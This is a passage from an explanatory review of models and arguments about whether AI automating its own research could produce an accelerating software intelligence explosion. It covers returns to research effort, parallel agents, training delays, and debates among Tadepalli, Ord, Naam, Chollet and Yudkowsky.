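| 90% | 10 | 100 | about 370 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | about 130,000 |

If σ is zero, no task can substitute for another, and the limit with 90 per cent of tasks automated is a factor of ten. Tadepalli uses a σ of 0.61, taken from an Epoch AI model of automation in the whole economy, because no one has estimated it for research tasks. At that value, the limit rises to a factor of about 370.

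For progress to keep accelerating, both limits have to rise fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Tadepalli assumes that each one per cent advance in AI technology raises efficiency by η (eta) per cent and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ (mu) per cent. He then defines two kinds of returns:

efficiency returns = λη / β

capability returns = λμ / ((1 − σ)β)

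The efficiency returns correspond to r. The capability returns are the number of times the limit in the table doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress keeps accelerating only if both are above one, and in the long run the smaller of the two determines how strongly it accelerates. If the capability returns were ten and the efficiency returns were 0.9, progress would eventually slow down.

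In Tadepalli's model, an acceleration can last even though the human share of research never reaches zero, as long as that share shrinks quickly enough. Forethought, by contrast, starts from fully automated research. Tadepalli's condition is easier to check against present data, because AI is already taking over research tasks but has not yet fully automated research.

### Inferring the automated share from time horizons

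No one has published a full list of AI research tasks with a record of which ones AI can do. Anthropic has sorted its own model research into 378 categories and rated how far AI has automated each, but it publishes only the totals. Tadepalli therefore infers the share of AI research that is automated from METR's time horizons. He assumes that a model can do every task up to its time horizon and none that are longer, so the automated share is the share of all working hours that people spend on those shorter tasks.

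He estimates how working hours divide between short and long tasks using 96 tasks from METR's tests that skilled people had completed under timed conditions. For tasks longer than four hours, he fits a Pareto distribution, in which the share of work in tasks above a given length shrinks by the same fraction each time that length doubles. The fitted exponent is 1.31, so each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. If people still did 40 per cent of the work, one doubling would leave them with 16 per cent and another with about 6.5 per cent.

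According to METR, time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. Some of this growth came from larger training runs, which could not keep growing on a fixed stock of chips, so Tadepalli attributes only 46 per cent of it to software. At that rate, better software alone would shrink the share of work that only people can do by about 69 per cent a year. Comparing this with the growth of research staff at leading AI companies gives capability returns of 3.45. Each time cumulative research effort doubles, the share of work that only people can do falls to about two-fifths of its previous size, and the limit on research effort rises 11-fold.

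His estimate of r, the efficiency returns, is 1.07, which is lower than most other published estimates. Both conditions therefore hold at his central values, but both 95 per cent intervals include values below one, and the interval for capability runs from 0.60 to 8.22.

Tadepalli also ran 200,000 simulations, drawing the inputs for each from ranges that he chose to span the published evidence. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of them, only the capability condition in 37 per cent, only the efficiency condition in seven per cent, and neither in the remaining seven per cent. The 49 per cent depends on the ranges he chose, and he warns that it is not the probability of a software intelligence explosion. He considers the data too noisy to support a precise probability.

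The simulations give median returns to capability of 2.01, below the central estimate of 3.45, because the central values for σ and the exponent of task lengths are well above the middle of their sampled ranges. Even so, returns to efficiency were lower than returns to capability in 80 per cent of the simulations. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest growth in efficiency produced a lasting acceleration, compared with 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest growth.

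### Weak points in the estimate

The exponent of 1.31 rests on only 15 tasks, because most of the tasks people completed for METR took less than four hours. The longest took 18.5 hours. If Tadepalli fits the curve to all tasks longer than one hour, the exponent drops to 0.52, and each doubling of the time horizon automates only 30 per cent of the remaining work. The capability returns would then be about 1.4. If σ were also zero, they would be about 0.5, and capability would hold back progress more than efficiency does. Data from open-source programmers give a higher exponent, 1.87, but the programmers were asked to choose jobs they expected to finish within two hours.

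Extending the curve far beyond the data implies that tasks longer than a working month make up only about 0.6 per cent of research work. This seems low for a field in which projects often last many months, unless people can divide nearly all of those projects into shorter, separate tasks. It is uncertain whether they can, since later parts of a project often depend on the results of earlier ones.

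Tadepalli also assumes that the spread of task lengths stays the same as AI improves. But if coding becomes nearly free, a company may start larger projects, and its staff may spend more time checking AI's output. This new work for people would replace some of the work AI took over, so the human share would shrink more slowly than one would expect from the time horizons.

The length of a task may not be what makes it hard for AI. An experienced researcher might need five minutes to see that a surprising result is a measurement error, and a model that can write code for days might still miss it. METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, so they leave out much of this judgement. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people at optimisation problems, even when the people have eight to 40 hours, but often fail at complex debugging. They also cite a study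 in which reviewers rated AI's research ideas highly compared with those of human researchers, and another that found weaknesses in AI's research taste and execution.

Tadepalli's model leaves out experimental compute, although he calls it one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. If research needs a certain number of experiments and nothing can replace them, a fixed stock of chips limits research in the same way as a task that AI can never take over. Neither of his two kinds of progress could then raise the limit on research effort, unless better algorithms reduced the compute that experiments need. The omission matters even without such a strict limit, because counting experimental compute as part of past research effort lowers the capability returns to about 2.6, still well above one, but lowers the efficiency returns to 0.8, which is below one.

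The model may be too pessimistic in one respect. If AI became better than any person at choosing research directions, Tadepalli would count this only as higher efficiency on a task that AI could already do. Some forecasters, however, expect superhuman research taste to be a main cause of rapid progress.

### Accelerations that are real but brief

Tadepalli's conditions concern the long run, but AI could speed up its own development for a while and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues think such growth spurts are likely, because AI will probably be better at improving some parts of model training than others. They expect it to help most where results are easy to check, such as making trained models run faster. It may help less with the basic design of a model, where a proper test can require a large training run.

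A spurt of this kind ends because the part that AI improves becomes a smaller share of the whole. Suppose that AI can improve a part of training that uses 90 per cent of the computing power, but not the other ten per cent. Suppose also that λ is 1, β is 0.6 and research effort rises in proportion to overall efficiency. Progress would then keep accelerating if AI could improve all of training. With ten per cent out of its reach, the growth rate of efficiency rises by only about nine per cent, peaking when overall efficiency has doubled and the improvable part uses 80 per cent of the computing power. By the time efficiency has risen fivefold, it is growing about a quarter more slowly than at the start, and it can never rise more than tenfold.

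The part that AI is improving can also reach a ceiling, and better AI would not restart progress on it. If progress stalls because another part lags behind, the acceleration can resume as soon as AI learns to improve that part. A company whose progress stalled would therefore need to know which part was responsible before it could tell whether the acceleration was over.

A spurt would be just as hard to recognise while it was happening. During the first doubling in the example, the company would measure a real acceleration in overall efficiency. To find out whether it could last, someone would have to check which parts AI was improving and how much computing power each part still used.

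### The apple-picking model

In a 2026 essay, Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty describe another way AI's contribution could run out. In their apple-picking model of AI research, possible improvements are like apples at different heights, and an AI model can reach only those below a certain height. As Tadepalli explains, this height plays the same role as capability in his own model, but Cunningham and Shetty treat AI labour as abundant. AI can therefore quickly pick everything within its reach, after which extra copies of the same AI model add nothing.

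Suppose that people would find 100 equally difficult improvements over the next two years, and that a new AI model can find 40 of them in a month. Progress is extremely fast that month, but people then need more than a year to find the other 60, or longer if the improvements vary in difficulty and AI has found the easier ones. Progress speeds up again only when a new model can find improvements that the previous one could not, so lasting progress depends on how quickly AI becomes able to make harder improvements.

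Cunningham and colleagues count such diminishing returns among the best evidence against a self-sustaining acceleration, and write that people have widely observed them informally. The small gains that AI made in METR's tests on the NanoGPT speedrun are consistent with the model but don't confirm it. People had already optimised the starting version heavily, so few easy improvements were left, and the test gives little idea of how much AI could improve less explored parts of AI research.

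The two models differ on what is likely to be scarce. In Tadepalli's estimates, AI learns new tasks quickly enough, and the supply of AI labour is the more likely constraint. In the apple-picking model, labour is plentiful and only greater ability helps. A company could test which is closer to the truth by giving an AI system ten times the computing power for the same research problem. If the system found hardly any further improvements, its ability would be the constraint.

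Some hard discoveries may also make others easier. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could become very good at improving benchmark results without finding major breakthroughs, such as a way for models to learn efficiently in new environments. But they acknowledge that a system looking only for better benchmark results might come across such a method, and that narrow progress could then quickly become broader.

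### The comparison with mathematics

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to be able to do the remaining tasks soon. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now thinks that AI as good as the best human AI researchers is only a couple of years away, and possibly a couple of months. He expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and considers 2027 plausible.

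Patel expects this mainly because of AI's progress in mathematics. In passages quoted by the blog Noahpinion, he recalls that in 2023 a model could not reliably add four-digit numbers. Three years later, by his account, AI took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a handful of famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. He attributes this success to persistence and an ability to connect ideas from many neighbouring fields, and he argues that the same strengths are useful in AI research. In both fields, developers can also check a model's answers, so the model can practise thousands of times.

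Patel doesn't deny that AI picks the low-hanging fruit first. He thinks there is a lot of it, because no person has the patience or the breadth of knowledge to find it all. He also thinks AI's reach will keep rising with practice. He therefore disagrees with the apple-picking model about how many improvements lie within reach and how soon the next AI model can reach more.

AI research is harder to check than mathematics, however. A computer can verify a formal proof quickly and with near certainty, whereas a company may have to train a large model to learn whether a new method works at full scale. AI research is most like mathematics in this respect when a test is fast and has a single numerical goal, as in the NanoGPT speedrun. The AI models that METR tested on the speedrun made only small gains, which suggests that good feedback may not be enough, though newer models might do much better.

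Even in mathematics, AI's abilities are uneven. In Li and Litt (2026), *The Mathematician's Guide to AI*, the mathematician Daniel Litt is impressed by some of AI's results, including its solution of a problem Paul Erdős posed about distances between points. He says the models can carry out long calculations, combine known techniques and search enormous spaces. But he finds them weak at building theories and choosing the right questions, which drive much of the progress in mathematics. Litt was speaking before the prize-problem result that Patel cites, but solving a famous problem doesn't show that AI can decide which problems are worth solving.

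The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects a similar divide in AI development. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), he predicts that within a few years models will be superhuman at the engineering needed to run large numbers of chips together. He thinks this will make experiments much easier without making the models themselves dramatically different. On this view, good ideas would then matter more than good engineering, and coming up with them would be left to people.

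Patel has found that success in mathematics can be a misleading sign of general ability. In *Grant Sanderson*, an interview with the creator of the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, he recalls asking Sanderson three years earlier whether an AI that could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad would be AGI. Sanderson had expected it to be one more benchmark, and Patel concedes that Sanderson was right. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel also accepts that present models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive. He rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all office work.

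If Patel is right about the remaining tasks, Tadepalli's capability condition would be met, but his efficiency condition would still be in doubt. The efficiency condition holds in 56 per cent of his simulations, so certainty about capability would raise the share with a lasting acceleration only from 49 to 56 per cent. AI researchers as good as the best people, running in large numbers, could make progress much faster than today. Whether progress then kept accelerating would depend on how quickly they could make AI labour cheaper as the easier ways of doing so ran out.

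## Limits on speed from parallel work and training time

Even AI researchers as good as the best human researchers would have to wait for the results of some experiments before starting others, and a better model can't help with research until a company has trained it. Adding AI researchers shortens these delays only up to a point.

### More researchers or faster ones

The exponent λ in the growth equation describes how much a larger workforce speeds up research. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make progress only ten times as fast, because 100^0.5 is 10. A project that would have taken 100 weeks takes ten, but uses ten times as many working hours in total. A million times as many researchers would make progress a thousand times as fast.

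Parallel researchers lose some of their effort to duplication. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a second identical factory doubles output, but a second copy of a research paper is worth almost nothing. Extra researchers help only if they can divide a problem into different useful parts and combine the results. Copies of one AI model may be especially bad at this because they share biases. Trammell suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have. But he expects AI teams to eventually become more varied than human ones, because neural networks are much easier to alter than brains.

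Research also involves steps that must follow one another. Suppose a laboratory tests ten versions of a training method each week and builds the next ten on the best of them. After five weeks it has run 50 experiments. It could get the same answer in one week by testing every combination at once, but that would take 100,000 experiments. Extra researchers can't save the other four weeks unless they have enough chips to run those experiments or can predict most of the results.

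Faster researchers avoid some of these losses. In a passage quoted by Noahpinion, Patel says that AI models already work at about ten times human speed and don't stop for nights or weekends, so each automated researcher could do roughly 50 times as much work in a week as a person. With a λ of 0.5, hiring 50 times as many people would make research only about seven times as fast. But faster researchers don't shorten the time experiments take to run. If a project spends half its time waiting for experiments, researchers who do 50 times as much work in a week would finish it only about twice as fast.

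A company may be able to run AI agents that are both numerous and fast. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects there could soon be billions of AI agents that are better than the best people at almost everything and think much faster. More able agents could also spend less time waiting for experiments, if they needed fewer of them to reach the same result.

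### A limit on how many can work at once

With a fixed λ, a large enough workforce can make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of finding, making and testing improvements.

He therefore adds what he calls parallelization technology, the tools and methods that let many researchers work on a problem at once. Examples include a simulator that lets engineers test factory changes side by side and software that coordinates teams of AI agents. Research effort then depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the means of using them together. If a company has a million AI researchers but can coordinate only 10,000, the other 990,000 add nothing until its methods improve.

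Whether self-improvement keeps accelerating depends on how quickly those methods improve. If they improve at least as fast as the workforce grows, the usual threshold for r still applies. If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the technology itself improves, progress still accelerates without limit, but takes longer to do so. If they improve more slowly still, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely. In Trammell's model, an r below one would still rule out a lasting acceleration, but an r above one would no longer be enough to predict one.

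AI systems doing research should be easier to coordinate than people, since copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and experimental records directly. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain when AI takes over from human researchers. But the workforce could keep growing after that, and hardly anyone has studied how quickly coordination methods would improve. Trammell proposes giving ever larger groups of agents the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, for a fixed time. Fixing the time would help distinguish losses caused by working in parallel from losses caused by running out of good ideas.

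### What groups of agents have achieved

The futurist Ramez Naam, who doubts more generally that the feedback loop can sustain itself, thinks that people who model self-improvement expect far too much of large groups. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, he accepts that more agents can solve many problems faster, but argues that they do much less to help a group solve harder problems. He thinks the clearest evidence from larger groups points to gains that are at best logarithmic, meaning that each tenfold increase in agents adds the same amount.

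The table compares logarithmic gains with the gains under three values of λ. In the logarithmic column, the first tenfold increase produces the same gain as it does when λ is 0.5.

| Increase in researchers | λ = 1 | λ = 0.7 | λ = 0.5 | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 10 | 5 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 100-fold | 100 | 25 | 10 | 5.3 |
| 10,000-fold | 10,000 | 630 | 100 | 9.6 |
| 1,000,000-fold | 1,000,000 | 16,000 | 1,000 | 14 |

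Logarithmic gains of this kind would be too weak to sustain self-improvement. If each doubling of efficiency takes a fixed percentage more research than the last, the research needed grows exponentially, while the extra AI researchers from each doubling raise the pace of research by only a constant amount.

Naam contrasts this evidence with two papers that predict or allow for an intelligence explosion. In Eth and Davidson's illustrative model, twice as many researchers do twice as much research, so λ is one. Chan and colleagues assume that doubling the research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast, which corresponds to a λ of about 1.4. A hundredfold increase in labour would then make progress about 570 times as fast. Past growth rates give little help in choosing between these values, because they can be used to estimate only r, the ratio of λ to β. The choice matters most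 when a company first adds a huge AI workforce, since λ determines how much progress then speeds up.

However, Naam measures how much harder a problem a larger group can solve, while the growth equation depends on how much faster the group makes progress. A larger group that only works faster could still speed up AI research a great deal if a smaller group would have found the next improvements later. His objection is much stronger if self-improvement depends on conceptual breakthroughs that a small group would never make, as he expects. He also wishes there were more data, and says that better ways of dividing up problems could change the result.

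Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, the largest gain came from going from one agent to ten. A group of 100 did far better than groups of 10 or 30 when all had two hours, but the smaller groups caught up when they had longer, so the extra agents mainly made the work faster. The article also reports that researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley, found that teams beat single agents on some benchmarks even when the single agents had plenty of time and resources. On one task, only the team finished. It isn't clear how far these few examples generalise.

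The most famous case is the Millennium Prize problem that impressed Patel, on the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that about 10,000 agents had solved it in 88 hours. If λ is one, the same work would take one agent a century. If λ is 0.5, 10,000 agents are only a hundred times as fast as one, and a single agent could have finished in about a year, assuming that it could solve the problem at all. OpenAI's Noam Brown told Patel that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well, but that the company had not tested this because such runs are expensive. He credited the group of agents with less than 10 per cent of the result and the power of the underlying model with the rest.

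Toby Ord estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for groups of agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This range is close to what economists find for human teams and lower than the values in both papers that Naam criticises. λ may rise as models practise working in groups. According to Brown, earlier models had learned to reason alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. OpenAI now trains some models in groups. The Microsoft and Berkeley team found that groups helped most on long tasks where agents could check their progress, and Understanding AI notes that AI research fits this description well.

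Another reason to expect improvement is that developers have only begun to work on coordination. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that social scientists have spent a century studying how hierarchy, team size and disagreement affect groups, and that almost none of this research has been applied to AI. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* describes systems in which people still assigned each agent a fixed role. People may not have to design better arrangements themselves. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, the writer of One Useful Thing, who teaches managers, says he had expected groups of agents to need careful construction, much like a company, but that he was wrong and AI can learn to organise work too. None of these sources gives a figure for λ at a million agents. Brown himself doesn't expect groups to make AI research a hundred times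 as fast any time soon, though he doesn't rule out three times.

### Waiting for the next model

Some software improvements immediately help AIs that do research. If they find a way to run their own model on half the computing power, the company can run twice as many copies the same day. A better pretraining method makes them more capable only after the company has used it to train a new model, which can take months. Until then, they have to look for ideas that are increasingly hard to find with the abilities they already have.

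The growth equation ignores this delay. In the earlier example with an r of 2 (λ = 1 and β = 0.5), ten doublings of efficiency took ten months, because each improvement immediately made the researchers more productive. If they instead benefit only when a new model arrives, the same ten doublings take about 16.5 months with a new model every three months, and about 21 months with one every six. Progress still accelerates in both cases, but less than the equation implies. The delay matters most when r is high, because a wait of a few months has little effect on slower progress.

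In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson treat training time as one of two major obstacles, alongside the fixed supply of chips for experiments. They expect training time to slow progress but think there are plausible ways around it. Better algorithms have made training more efficient in the past, so companies could keep shortening their training runs as the software improved.

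The more a company uses a gain in efficiency to shorten its training runs, the less it can use that gain to increase effective compute. If efficiency doubles, the company can train an equally capable model in half the time or use twice the effective compute in the same time. It can also split the gain, cutting the time by 29 per cent and raising effective compute by 41 per cent. If efficiency doubled with every generation and the company always split the gain this way, starting with a four-month run, the fifth run would take one month and use four times the effective compute of the first.

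Developers can also improve a model without repeating its pretraining, by fine-tuning it (training it a little further for a particular purpose) or giving it better instructions and tools. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which single innovations of this kind often improved performance in particular areas by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and occasionally by as much as a hundredfold increase would. But such gains may run out if the underlying model stays the same. Ord thinks an agent is very unlikely to take off merely by redesigning its own scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work.

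### Generation time

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord calls the time taken by one trip round the feedback loop the generation time. When a microphone is 30 metres from its loudspeaker, each trip takes about a tenth of a second, so an equation that treats the feedback as continuous works well. With AI, a trip may take months, so the continuous equation can be badly misleading.

A model that ignores training time goes wrong most clearly when it predicts a singularity, meaning growth to infinity in finite time. If every generation of AI takes six months, only twenty fit into ten years. Each adds a finite amount, so the total after ten years is finite, however large the gains are. The same holds if generations get shorter but never fall below some minimum length.

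A singularity therefore requires the generation time to approach zero quickly. Ord takes an example from Solomonoff, who imagined AI researchers taking over the work of making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If the second generation instead took half as long as the first, the third a third as long and the fourth a quarter, the generation time would still approach zero, but too slowly. Starting with a generation of one year, about 12,400 generations would fit into the first ten years, but no finite period would contain infinitely many.

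The size of each gain matters much less. If infinitely many generations fit into a finite time, the same gain in each one is enough for a singularity. Even shrinking gains can be enough if their total has no upper limit.

The following table shows three invented paths, each starting from a capability of 1 and a first generation of six months. On the first path, every generation takes six months, and capability doubles in the first generation, then rises fourfold, 16-fold and 256-fold in the next three. On the other two, each generation doubles capability and takes half as long as the last, but on one of them no generation can take less than a week.

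| Time from start | Fixed at six months, growing gains | Halving without limit | Halving to a minimum of one week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 9 months | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 12 months | 8 | infinite | 64 |
| 18 months | 128 | – | about 4 billion |
| 24 months | 32,768 | – | about 3 × 10^17 |

The first path grows faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity. In the usual growth equation, any growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Other continuous equations allow faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity, for example if the rate of improvement is proportional to A × log A, but only within a narrow range. Ord argues that when each trip round the loop takes time, an acceleration normally produces this kind of growth.

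He thinks a minimum generation time is likely. The loops that contribute to AI progress take anywhere from seconds (redesigning a scaffold) to months (improving pretraining) to decades (developing a new way of making chips), and the quickest ones improve only a small part of the system. He therefore finds it plausible that progress would accelerate while AI shortened the generations, then settle into a much faster exponential, then level off as it neared some limit on capability. The path with a one-week minimum goes through the first two of these stages.

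### Very fast growth without a singularity

Progress could be very fast even without a singularity. If capability grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after, and the pattern continued, it would rise about 310-fold in a year but would not reach infinity at any finite date. Even a constant speed-up could be dangerous. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast and changed nothing else, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human rate.

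An apparent singularity can also result from how progress is measured. If engineers measure an AI system by the average time it works before making a mistake, that time becomes infinite when the system reaches 100 per cent reliability, but only on the given set of tasks. METR's time horizon is a somewhat similar measure, and Ord notes that it could become infinite while the model still lacked other abilities, such as creativity or learning from few examples.

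Measurements of r can't show whether growth would end in a singularity either, because that depends on the whole future course of the loop. They are more useful for judging whether progress is accelerating now, though that also depends on how long each generation takes. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the later stage in which models learn from tasks with checkable answers.

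## Whether more intelligence keeps paying off, and how far software can improve

Even if AI researchers never had to wait for an experiment or a training run, self-improvement would fade unless each gain in intelligence led to enough further gains. People argued about whether it would long before anyone could estimate r for AI, drawing on the evolution of the brain, the history of science and ideas about what intelligence is. They also disagreed about how much room there is for improvement.

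### What evolution suggests

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) compares AI self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, which grows if each neutron leads to more than one new neutron on average. In the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, the average was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons appeared after a delay. Without the delay, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same average. Yudkowsky thinks AI could have both a high return on each improvement and a short delay before the AI can use that improvement.

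His evidence for the high return comes from human evolution. *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* took to evolve from the ape-like *Australopithecus*, so later improvements to the brain don't seem to have been much harder than earlier ones. He reasons that if evolution, a blind process, could keep improving brains at a steady pace, an AI that got better at the task with every improvement should speed up.

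Each part of this argument is open to doubt. Yudkowsky thinks that selection for intelligence probably grew stronger over time, in which case the later improvements received more selection pressure. No one has a scale for comparing the size of the two steps. He also accepts that the problems that were hard for evolution may differ from those that are hard for engineers.

Even if constant effort adds the same amount of intelligence each year, r is at most one, so an AI that took over the work would at best improve exponentially, and its growth rate would not rise. Yudkowsky describes the evolutionary curve as linear or moderately better than linear, and r is above one only if the curve was better than linear.

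Yudkowsky also argues from brain size. Human brains are about four times as large as those of chimpanzees and use about a fifth of the body's energy. If extra thinking had been worth little, better mental algorithms would have let the brain shrink while doing the same work. It grew instead, so better algorithms must have made a larger brain more worthwhile. This counts against the view that every equal gain in ability takes ten times as much hardware, but Yudkowsky concedes that it reveals very little about the size of the returns. Evolution also selected for surviving offspring, not scientific ability, so a larger brain could have helped an ancestor outwit rivals without enabling it to solve any new kind of problem.

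People have landed on the Moon and chimpanzees haven't, but this may not be due to intelligence alone, since people are also more numerous and use language to pass on what they learn. If the decisive change was the ability to accumulate knowledge, it may have been a one-time gain that further intelligence can't repeat. Yudkowsky replies that humans may be only one per cent of the way past this threshold, since AI systems could copy complete skills from one mind to another. He considers the objection that the first one per cent may have brought most of the benefit, and answers that the printing press seems to have brought larger gains than speech or writing did.

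*The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) makes a related distinction between individual intelligence and "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, for example with tools. Human intelligence has changed little while technology has improved enormously, so a civilisation's achievements are a poor measure of what extra intelligence alone would add. Developers could test whether sharing skills more fully keeps helping by comparing groups of models that only exchange messages with groups that also share what they have learned, but no measurement of AI can show how much of the human advantage came from language.

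### Optimisation power and recalcitrance

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expressed the problem as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. Suppose an AI does all the work of improving itself, and its optimisation power rises in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls, intelligence grows faster than exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the AI gains the same absolute amount of intelligence each year.

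If A in the growth equation stands for intelligence, optimisation power corresponds to R^λ and recalcitrance to A^(β−1). Recalcitrance therefore falls as A grows whenever β is below one, even though each doubling of A still takes more work than the last. Bostrom's ratio describes the same threshold as r, and researchers still need to find out how recalcitrance changes as AI improves.

*Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* finds that evidence from industry is ambiguous about whether technologies get easier to improve. In many industries with exponentially falling costs, production doubles in less time than costs take to halve, so the falling costs may simply reflect growing effort. Advances from outside an industry also reduce its costs.

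### Arguments that difficulty rises too fast

In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves argued that scientists face a "complexity brake". The more they learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to go further. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, the argument is that human-level AI requires software as well as hardware, and that developers could get the software by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought scientists were unlikely to understand the brain well enough by 2045 unless science accelerated massively. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* recounts his comparison with a bird, whose flight nobody could simulate from an anatomical diagram alone.

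AI developers have since made most of their progress by building from scratch, training neural networks on huge amounts of text without first working out how the brain thinks. The argument from neuroscience is therefore much weaker now. It was also mainly about when human-level AI would arrive, and less about what such an AI could do next. The broader claim about complexity resembles the argument about the burden of knowledge, which should be lighter for AI.

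In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Naam supports his doubts with a calculation that assumes the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor 40 per cent more intelligent than itself. That successor could add only another 19 per cent, and no later AI would be more than twice as intelligent as the first.

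These figures follow if every designer starts from scratch and has the same amount of time. If the human team has an intelligence of 1 and the first AI has an intelligence of 2, the AI can do twice as much work as the team, so it can produce a mind that is twice as hard to design, with an intelligence of 2.8. Later designs approach 4. But the conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that designers start from scratch. If each AI builds on the work already done, the same square rule takes intelligence from 2 to 4, 6 and 8 in equal periods. This corresponds to an r of 0.5, so growth still slows in percentage terms, but intelligence has no upper limit. The essayist Gwern quotes another version of Naam's passage, in which the AI's successor would be only 70 per cent as intelligent as the AI.

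The computer scientists Andrew Majot and Roman Yampolskiy have also written about diminishing returns in self-improving AI. In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), the AI researcher François Chollet used a simulation to illustrate such an argument. It modeled a field with 100 possible discoveries, each having a random impact and requiring a random amount of effort between 0 and 100. Researchers arrived one after another, and each spent 100 units of effort on the best discoveries left. On average, the first researcher achieved an impact of 801, the second 310 and the third 246.

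Chollet concluded that the impact of successive discoveries falls exponentially, and applied this to an AI that gets faster with every discovery. If each discovery is worth ten per cent less than the one before, their total value can never exceed ten times that of the first. The AI's speed therefore levels off while its discoveries keep shrinking, so progress slows towards zero. He acknowledged that progress could be exponential for a while if there were enough large discoveries to make.

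His simulation doesn't support the exponential decline, however. The total impact after one, two and three researchers is 801, 1,111 and 1,357, so it grows roughly as the square root of effort. Total impact would then double each time cumulative effort quadrupled, and r would again be 0.5 until the easier discoveries ran out. An AI in this position would slow down in percentage terms, but would stagnate much later than it would under exponential decline. Chollet chose evenly spread difficulties because he had no data, and said he had not tested the model. If difficulties vary by orders of magnitude, as Forethought suggests they may in software, r could be quite different.

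### Whether intelligence depends on its surroundings

Chollet made a broader case in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky answered it point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

Chollet denied that general intelligence exists. He cited a theorem that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems, and inferred that every intelligence is specialised. Yudkowsky replied that most of the problems the theorem covers have no pattern, whereas the real world has many. A simple rule can estimate how often any biased coin lands heads without being given the bias in advance. A person can also spot a repeating sequence that this rule would miss, and is more general in that sense. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out AI becoming more general than people.

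Chollet also argued that ability comes largely from upbringing, tools and culture. He said that a clever person who grew up in the jungle would achieve little, and that people with exceptionally high IQs don't gain exceptional power over the world. Yudkowsky objected that the brains of the cleverest people are still very similar to everyone else's. No one has had a brain a hundred times as large or ten thousand times as fast, he said, so differences between people are weak evidence of what such a brain could do. He also asked why Chollet's argument wouldn't rule out the large gap between humans and chimpanzees.

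His main example in the MIRI reply is AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go in three days, without studying human games, and became far better than any person. But practice at Go is easy to get and the score is clear, which is much less true of AI research, so the example leaves much of Chollet's point about the environment unanswered.

Chollet's last main claim was that science has progressed linearly despite exponentially growing effort. Yudkowsky broadly agreed about recent history, but blamed the way people organise science and did not expect a single unified AI to have the same problem. He also pointed out that the world economy has grown exponentially, but this does not refute Chollet, because the number of researchers grew as well. Whether progress looks linear also depends on the unit of measurement.

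In the AI Podcast interview *François Chollet*, Chollet accepts that recursive self-improvement is real, but says that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. Yudkowsky expects intelligent agents to find ways around most bottlenecks, though with some loss. In the MIRI reply, he guessed that if AI researchers thought a thousand times as fast, progress might be only 50 times as fast. His guess is close to the 32-fold increase that a thousand times the research labour would produce if σ is one and labour and compute have equal weights. The experiments proposed for measuring σ would also test this part of the dispute.

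### Growth without enough support, and growth with friction

Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* makes a more cautious case than Chollet's. Thorstad argues that there is too little support for the claim that growth will be sustained as an intelligence explosion requires, and this argument doesn't depend on showing that such growth is impossible. The hypothesis he criticises is demanding because it includes a break in history after which humanity's fate depends largely on how people interact with artificial agents.

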